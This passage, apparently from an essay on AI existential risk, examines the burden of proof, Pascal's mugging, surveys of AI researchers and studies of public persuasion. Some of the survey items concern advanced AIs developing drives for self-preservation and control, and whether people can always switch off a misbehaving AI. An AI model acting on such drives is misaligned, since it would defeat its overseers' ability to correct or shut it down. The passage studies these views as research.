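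Steinhardt started out mostly an engineer, but came to think that a serious engineer should give thought experiments a good deal of weight. Machine-learning systems have often changed in kind as they grew, which is a reason not to assume that future systems will resemble present ones. A reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another post in the series, complained that all his evidence for these changes came from engineering, and asked whether philosophers had ever predicted anything better. Steinhardt answered that each approach has strengths. He thought researchers relied on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and recommended something nearer to half and half.

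Engineers have missed some changes, but that doesn't make thought experiments accurate. Steinhardt also argues that experiments on current systems can teach philosophers more about future systems than they expect. In Bayesian terms, an engineer gives a thought experiment a likelihood ratio close to 1, while a philosopher gives it a much higher one. Even two people with the same prior will therefore disagree about the short argument, which relies heavily on thought experiments.

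### Who has to prove what

Sceptical people often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) applies this standard to the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim is ambitious and that its defenders haven't given enough support for the growth it assumes.

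The burden of proof again depends on the comparison. Karnofsky considers the objection that hardly any century can be the most important one in history. He thinks a reasonable starting figure for any given century is about 1 in 1,000, and admits that his own estimate for this one, 15–30%, is more than a hundred times higher. But he also cites a report that estimated the chance of human-level AI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't yet succeeded. Work began in earnest only in the 1950s, so a few decades of failure were only weak evidence against success, and the report's best guess in 2021 was a 20% chance of success by 2100. Someone who starts from 20% doesn't need extraordinary evidence to reach 50%. These figures are about AI's arrival and importance, so someone who expects catastrophe must still argue that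 AI would cause one.

The opposite demand is that AI companies show that their systems are safe. A drug company can't sell a new pill on the grounds that nobody has proved it deadly. Bensinger complains that AI is held to a much lower standard, since people seem content to hear that it might not kill everyone.

Both sides put the burden of proof on whoever could do the worse damage by being wrong, as courts and drug regulators do. Courts require strong proof of guilt because jailing an innocent person is terrible, and drug regulators require strong proof of safety because poisoning the public is terrible. Narayanan and Kapoor think the worse damage would come from a government that restricts people's freedom because of a speculative risk, so they say the "burden of evidence is thus asymmetric" and falls on those who want restrictions. Bensinger thinks it would come from a company whose mistake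 would be permanent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could know this if forecasts of that risk are as unreliable as they say. They promised to argue for the claim separately. The reader was still right to ask, because a claim that restrictions would raise the risk needs evidence as much as a claim that they would lower it.

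The economist Tyler Cowen tries to avoid the problem by appealing to ignorance. Alexander quotes him as saying that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring and nobody can foresee what AI will bring, so we should "take the plunge". Alexander replies that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, we would know nothing about it, but it would be strange to conclude that it was nothing to worry about. Cowen has a better point when he says that disaster is easier to describe than success. If people can always tell a convincing story of collapse, such stories should have a low likelihood ratio.

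Alexander thinks that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%, and needs a specific case for any other figure. But it's unclear how to apply this to AI. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a probability of 50%, and a person has to know something about AI to choose between them.

### Cautious predictions and cautious decisions

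Much of the disagreement about the burden of proof comes from using "conservative" in two senses. In an early work on AI alignment from 2001, Yudkowsky explained the difference with a toll bridge. A conservative forecast of the bridge's income assumes half the expected number of drivers. A conservative design for the bridge assumes ten times the expected number, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks.

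Someone who is conservative like an accountant says that AI will probably have modest effects, while someone who is conservative like an engineer won't build it until it would be safe even if its effects were enormous. The two could agree on every probability. Bensinger complains that researchers treat the accountant's caution as the only kind, and then rely on the modest forecast when they decide what to build.

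Alexander gives an example from early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. This was a careful report of the published studies, but using it as a reason to put off quarantines was reckless, because there was also no evidence that the virus couldn't spread that way.

The bridge analogy makes caution look easier than it is. Stronger girders cost money but don't endanger anyone, whereas a long delay to AI might also delay cures for diseases, and people could die waiting for them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader accepted this and asked that the policies also do some good if the risk is high. That is sensible, because a policy that would be harmless if the risk were 0.1% might be useless if it were 20%.

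### Arguments that sound too good

Some people hear the short argument, can't find anything wrong with it, and still don't believe it. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019) defends this response to clever arguments. When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He finally escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another, since Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

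Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors. If false arguments sound as convincing to you as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and under Bayes' rule you should keep your prior. He thinks most people are right to do this most of the time, because otherwise any smooth-talking swindler or politician could talk them into anything.

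The policy makes the most sense when you know little about the field, have been fooled in it before, or are hearing the argument from someone who has had years to practise. It also helps to have someone reliable to fall back on. Doctors can ignore an exciting new study because other people will repeat it, combine it with similar ones and report which findings hold up. The policy makes less sense for someone who knows enough to check the steps and has usually been right about such things.

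The short argument meets some of these conditions. It comes from people who have spent years refining it, and few listeners can check what it assumes about how AI systems learn. But a person who distrusts it can't settle the question by believing the professors, because Hinton and LeCun are both professors and they disagree. Ignoring the argument doesn't favour the sceptics either. If Ann and Ben both ignore it, Ann stays at 0.1% and Ben stays at 20%, so Ben is still very worried. Someone who works among people who fear AI may find the reassuring arguments strange and reject those instead. Alexander evidently trusts his own judgement on this subject, since he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%.

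He admits that the policy has a drawback, because people who never follow an argument to a strange conclusion will never find out that something everyone believes is wrong. In the comments on *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a law student who had studied the history of eugenics gave an example in the policy's favour. In *Buck v. Bell*, the case in which the US Supreme Court allowed compulsory sterilisation, the supporters' arguments convinced some of the most brilliant judges of the day. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons.

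### Tiny chances of vast harm

Even people who trust the reasoning may worry about its implications. Suppose a stranger says he will use magic to kill 100 billion billion people unless you give him five dollars. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance he is telling the truth. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives 100 million expected deaths, so it seems you should pay. If you lower the probability, he can raise the number of victims. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against it or met anyone who lives by it.

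Narayanan and Kapoor think similar reasoning strongly influences people who worry about AI. If extinction would prevent the existence of everyone who might ever be born, the loss is so large that preventing it becomes everyone's top priority, even if its probability is tiny. The same argument would justify any sacrifice to prevent any imaginable disaster, so it is a poor guide to which disasters to prevent.

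Many concerned people reply that their case doesn't need this argument. Bensinger thinks extreme disasters are likely, and says he wouldn't want AI to get major attention if extinction were very unlikely, because there are other dangerous technologies to worry about. Freitas Groff reaches a similar conclusion from much lower numbers, since averages of up to 4% are still far higher than one in a trillion. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. A 4% chance that they and their children would die would alarm most of them, even without counting future generations.

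Narayanan and Kapoor have a second objection, which these replies don't answer. They doubt that anyone can tell whether the chance of billions of deaths is 1% or one in a million. The difference matters because even a 1% chance would justify drastic policies, such as a halt to AI development. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. You would have to score each of them on about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better, or about a trillion under another common scoring rule.

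If they are right, a forecaster's record can't show whether a very low estimate of the risk is too high, or whether a 1% estimate is a thousand times too high. It also can't show that the true figure is tiny. Someone who says 20% is easier to argue with, because a claim that large has to rest on reasons other people can examine, and a 20% risk would matter even if the number of potential victims weren't vast.

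## How AI researchers respond to the argument

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates of Stanford University interviewed 97 AI researchers individually, presenting reasons to worry about the long-term risks of AI and asking for their responses. Gates had picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes eleven of the video calls, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

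The invitation offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, so researchers who dislike the subject had no particular reason to stay away. But few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards "friendly" people. Friendly people may accept a stranger's premise out of politeness, so the interviews are a better guide to researchers' objections than to how many researchers the argument convinces.

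Field later used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews. The most common objections included that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, that AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool rejects the second line of the short argument, while someone who thinks people can always switch it off can accept the first three lines and reject only the fourth.

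Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical pieces on the subject by other researchers in their field to philosophical ones. This fits Steinhardt's contrast between engineers and philosophers. For these researchers, the story about a machine that makes paperclips was probably a poor introduction to the subject.

### Tools and agents

Field turned the objections into nine statements and emailed a survey to 1,090 people, of whom 111 responded. Most of the recipients had written papers for NeurIPS. Field also included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement and the average rating in each group, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

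| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
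| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
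| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The 77% in the first row is not the share of experts who accept the short argument. Another statement, that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, drew 42% agreement. The two figures add up to 119%, so at least about 19% must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible because a catastrophe needn't involve AGI. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another worried about slow damage from fake news and growing inequality, which is much like Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

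Field found that people who thought AIs would be tools were also more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned. Field concludes that experts hold two distinct world views: AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

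The correlations between experts' answers can't show that experts fall into two camps. Field would have found the same kind of correlations if opinions ran smoothly from very relaxed to very worried, with most experts in the middle. Height and weight, for example, are correlated even though many people are neither large nor small.

The groups differed much more about control than about drives. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, with averages of 3.71 and 3.35. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while academics averaged 2.93. So many academics seem to accept something like instrumental convergence, but doubt that it would stop people from turning an AI off. The comparison is shaky, though, because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of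 one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

Partway through the survey, each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. One was an excerpt by Russell about alignment. Another was from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several new technologies. A third was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

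Participants liked Russell's text best and on average became slightly more worried after reading, but none of the effects was statistically significant. Some complained about the evidence. One objected to predicting the future from a line on a graph, since by that logic Moore's law would eventually lead to transistors smaller than physics allows. Another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

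Field takes the lack of movement as a sign that experts' world views are robust, but the experiment could as easily have been too small to detect a change. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, the difference between two average ratings is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised people's ratings by only about a quarter of a point. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would reduce the uncertainty, but probably not by enough for Field to detect an effect that small.

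### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field also asked how well the experts knew certain terms from AI safety research. Participants could choose "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" or "know it well". For instrumental convergence, 21% chose one of the last two answers and 63% chose one of the first two, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of the term. The actual figure is more than 37%, because it includes everyone who knew at least a little and some of the 63%.

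Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The experts who knew instrumental convergence best were less likely to say that people overstate the risks. Field calls this relationship strong in the conclusion, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the experts' answers.

Scalable oversight is the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among the experts who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But the first group had only about 26 people, so 15% is about four of them. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 on this statement is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were among the 26, then about four of the remaining 19 agreed, or 21%. The gap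 between 21% and 41% is still fairly large, but with so few people it could be due to chance.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the worry or the vocabulary came first. People who can define "transubstantiation" are more likely than others to be Catholics, but hardly anyone becomes a Catholic by learning the word. Similarly, a researcher who starts to worry about AI will probably read about it and pick up the vocabulary, while a sceptical researcher has less reason to.

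If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, people would become more worried as they learned more. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study hardly did, but most were superforecasters, so the result may not apply to AI researchers.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. According to the *FAQ* about its surveys, those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is consistent with Field's weak correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers are relaxed because nobody has explained the problem to them.

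People can also understand an idea without knowing its technical name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least 14% accepted roughly the idea without knowing much about the term.

### What thousands of researchers estimate

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its report on the latest round, lists 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round, all of whom had published in leading AI conferences or journals. The general question about existential risk is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

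In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered that question, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The median was then 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

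The median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose by only two points. Researchers tend to give round numbers. If 51 out of 100 people say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if just two people switch from 5% to 10%. A similarly small shift may have doubled the median here. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers already gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the question.

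These figures should be treated with caution because the answers depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers different versions of the question. In both 2022 and 2023, the median was 5% for the general version and 10% for a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI. But a disaster caused by loss of control can't be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Another version covered only the next hundred years, and its median in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the general version, which had no time limit.

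Estimates of when AI will surpass people, the first line of the short argument, vary even more with the wording. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Nobody is sure why the dates are 56 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

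AI Impacts also asked researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was that the argument had an "even chance" of being broadly correct. But researchers' median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them. Many apparently found the argument plausible but did not expect its most dramatic conclusion.

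Researchers who expect AI to turn out well may still take the risk seriously. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of the whole sample, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Researchers also disagreed about the best pace of development. In the latest round, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% preferred slower development, and 29% preferred the current pace. A larger share, 72%, wanted more safety research.

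The latest figures were nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the attack on Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll, in which the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. The sample is small, and a "major risk" could be much less severe than extinction, so the poll can't show whether researchers' estimates have risen.

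### Objections to the question and the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that people will build machines that can outdo them at every task, which not all researchers expect. He thinks almost any answers to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer careful studies of each risk to a poll about how much people should worry.

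Dietterich is right about the questions that assume human-level AI, but the general question about extinction doesn't include that assumption. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible could answer 0%. His other point, that most respondents aren't doing a careful risk analysis, is harder to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, agrees that the figures are rough guesses. She defends them because people used to say that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and this turned out to be false. The surveys are good enough to show that some researchers are worried, even if their individual guesses are poor.

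Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part, complained that the survey asked about extinction without describing how it would happen. The results for the different versions suggest that adding such a description might have raised researchers' estimates of the risk.

A question about extinction may also make people consider a danger they seldom think about. Portfolio cites another survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern about AI in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about 83% of respondents thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

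These results don't contradict the 10% median, since a person can think there is a 10% chance of losing their job and still worry more about a sick child. But it is hard to see why someone who believed there was a 10% chance that everyone dies would worry more about deepfakes. Some researchers may have been thinking mainly of the less deadly outcomes that the question also covers, as AI Impacts suspects. Others may have given a figure because they were asked for one, without believing it the way they believe everyday facts.

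In one experiment, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would be more likely to put 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair reply for researchers who are used to numbers, though it would be better to repeat the experiment with them.

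The other doubt is whether the researchers who respond are representative. In the latest round, AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers, and about 10% replied. In the sample, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, which is a very worrying estimate. Even if researchers with that view were three times as likely as the rest to reply, about 26% of everyone invited would still hold it.

The real bias is probably smaller. The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. There is also bias in the other direction, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk when they did. But Margaret Mitchell, who received an invitation and ignored it, points out that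 AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspects that busy senior people are less likely to answer such emails than junior ones.

### Salaries, identity and self-selection

Each side can explain the other's opinions without referring to the argument. Concerned people say that researchers whose income and reputations depend on AI don't want to believe it is dangerous. Sceptical people say that AI safety attracts people who were already frightened, and that these people then have jobs that depend on others being frightened too.

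If salaries made researchers sceptical, people in industry should be less worried than people in universities. AI Impacts compared the two groups in 2023 and found a median estimate of at least 5% in both. In Field's survey, people in industry were somewhat more likely than academics to think that the risks are overstated, with averages of 3.57 and 3.27, but only about 14 of them took part, so the difference could easily be chance. They also disagreed more than any other group, including safety researchers, with the claim that safety work wastes time.

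We can learn little from this evidence about the leading AI companies, where the most money is at stake. Their staff publish less and less in the conferences that AI Impacts uses, so the sample probably contains too few of them. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published with twelve current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger.

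So a salary from an AI company doesn't stop everyone from seeing the risk. But the interviews can't show what a typical employee thinks, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts. It admits that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, and a company might profit from making its product sound powerful. If a salary can explain both playing the danger down and playing it up, it doesn't explain much about why an employee does either.

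The effect of professional identity is harder to test. Hinton and Bengio became worried after careers building the technology, so identity can't always prevent a change of mind, but they are only two people. A better test would follow the same researchers for years to see whether their risk estimates change when they move between ordinary AI research and safety work. Gates and Field each questioned people during a single study, so they can't separate the effect of a job from the reasons for taking it.

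The evidence for self-selection has the same weakness. Field's seven safety researchers were far less likely than academics to think the risks are overstated. This could be because worried people choose safety work, or because people take such jobs for ordinary reasons and the research then persuades them. Either way, their opinions are not a random sample of what informed people think.

Self-selection has a limited effect on AI Impacts' results, because only about 10% of its respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman machines. Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding, which Scientific American notes has included grants from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk from AI very seriously. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has little need to please anyone,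 and that much of the money goes on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. She has also published objections to the case for AI risk, which someone who merely wanted to keep these funders happy would not have done.

If a salary would make someone sceptical whether or not AI is dangerous, we learn nothing about the danger from their scepticism. Nor do we learn anything from the worry of a safety researcher who would be worried either way. One response is to look at people with little at stake on either side. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey who had hardly thought about the question come closest, and their median answer was 5%. But they have also spent the least time checking whether the argument works.

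## How the general public responds to the argument

Most people's income and reputation don't depend on whether AI is dangerous, and few have spent years thinking about the question. Their responses therefore show more clearly than researchers' responses how the argument affects people who have no stake in it.

### One short text at a time

In 2024 AI Impacts tested its list of arguments on about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. It describes the procedure in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Ten of the texts were arguments for AI risk. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction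 but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

Participants were fairly worried before they read anything. Their mean estimate was 24% and their median was 11%, close to the 10% that AI researchers gave in AI Impacts' latest survey.

In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same estimate after reading the texts as before, while 20% (about 100 people) gave a higher one and 15% (about 75) a lower one. If the texts had no effect and people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. For one person who started at 24%, that rise would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, so the argument would have counted as very weak evidence.

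The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control. They described people using new power to build a future that others would hate, dangerous technologies spreading faster, and events moving too quickly for anyone to manage. Arguments about AI systems as rivals came next, including the gorilla comparison and the argument about capable agents with bad goals, which is closest to the short argument. Two of the ten arguments did worse than the text about music.

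AI Impacts found that last result discouraging, because participants also rated the music text the third most compelling. They may simply have found it a good argument that AI will make music. But each text had only about 45 readers. Perhaps nine raised their estimate and seven lowered it, so much of the ranking could be chance.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all, although people who worry about AI use it often. A likely reason is that typical experts put the risk at between 0.4% and 5%, according to the argument as given in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has a reason to worry less. Some people may therefore have become less worried because they listened to the experts, so the result isn't evidence that people ignore expert opinion.

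Counterarguments had a much clearer effect. Forty people saw each argument with a few objections listed underneath, and 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept theirs the same. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The objections were brief, and one reader suggested adding a reply to each to see whether estimates would rise again.

The objections were not necessarily better than the arguments. Most Americans have seen a film in which machines take over, so their first estimates probably already included that worry, while the objections may have been new to them.

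Participants' estimates also depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading any arguments, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to set a slider to the same position twice. Some apparent changes of mind were therefore probably accidental. Others are hard to explain, such as that of a participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

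### A talk and a debate

A few lines of text may be too little to persuade anyone. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard spent about an hour on the case for AI risk. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, asking, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

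In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report surveys of the event's audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which for one person would be a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the subject.

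| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The obvious explanation, that the argument moves people only the first time they hear it, doesn't by itself account for why all the groups started with about the same estimates. People who already knew the argument well should have started higher than the newcomers. Perhaps the only newcomers who attend such a talk are those who already suspect that everyone will die. Consistent with this, the audience's mean before the talk was about twice that of AI Impacts' participants, although the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI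 companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers.

The survey's timing may also partly explain the pattern in the table. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, so someone who had just learned a lot might decide that they had previously known only "a little". This would put the people most impressed by the talk in the top row. Only two of the ten experts changed their views.

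The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much estimates would have risen after an hour's talk about AI by someone else. Some people may have given higher figures out of politeness. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the rise of 6.4 points overstates the effect. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The result is still good evidence that an hour's discussion can change the views of people who know little about the subject, at least briefly.

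An earlier audience moved the other way. At a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian public debate series, on 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion at the start and 33% disagreed.

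The sceptical side won the Munk debate because the winner is the side that gains votes, but it gained few. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3% of the audience changed their opinions, while Global Nerdy put the sceptics' gain at 4%. By either count, nearly two-thirds still believed in the threat at the end. More people may have switched than these figures suggest, since switches in opposite directions cancel out.

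At Harvard, a moderator put the objections to Soares, who answered them. At the Munk debate, two well-known scientists argued the objections themselves, so the sceptics' small gain there fits AI Impacts' finding that counterarguments lower people's estimates of the risk. But the two audiences voted on different questions nearly three years apart, and neither vote shifted much.

### Messages and messengers

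In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, and were the worst or second-worst for most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth.

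Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond poorly to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. If the first reason were right, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, should have had little effect on the public, but it had a large one. They answer that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is a fair reply, but it implies that unfamiliarity is the main obstacle and that the fear of death matters little.

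The test measured which message people preferred, not which one changed their beliefs. People can prefer a different message and still think extinction is possible. The comparison is useful to a campaigner who must choose one slogan, but it can't show that hearing about extinction has no effect on people. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about it raise concern slightly.

Some critics suspect that the argument persuades because it describes software as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such language between January and May 2026. They randomly assigned 815 Americans to read one of five packets of articles. Four were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, with phrases such as "how they think" either left in or edited out. The human-like wording made little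 or no difference to people's views. This is slight evidence against the critics, but none of the four packets made the case for AI risk, and years of exposure to such language might affect people more than one sitting does.

The 97 people who read the fifth packet, which contained extracts from three articles about catastrophic dangers, did become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for this change, a measure of how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another. Readers also had less faith in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. But the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the short argument.

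The finding on safety testing is less reliable than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. The wording of the second set may have led to gloomier answers. They could have checked this by comparing readers of the alarming packet with readers of the neutral ones, who answered the same questions, but they report only the change within the first group. The result on AI's effect on society is more trustworthy because that question was the same both times.

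The messenger may matter as well. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which people turned a dial to show their reaction to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard of. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

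The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The firm gives no sample size and didn't assign people to scripts at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Participants in the first round supported all six policies the firm described, such as an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

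### Priority, probability and rank

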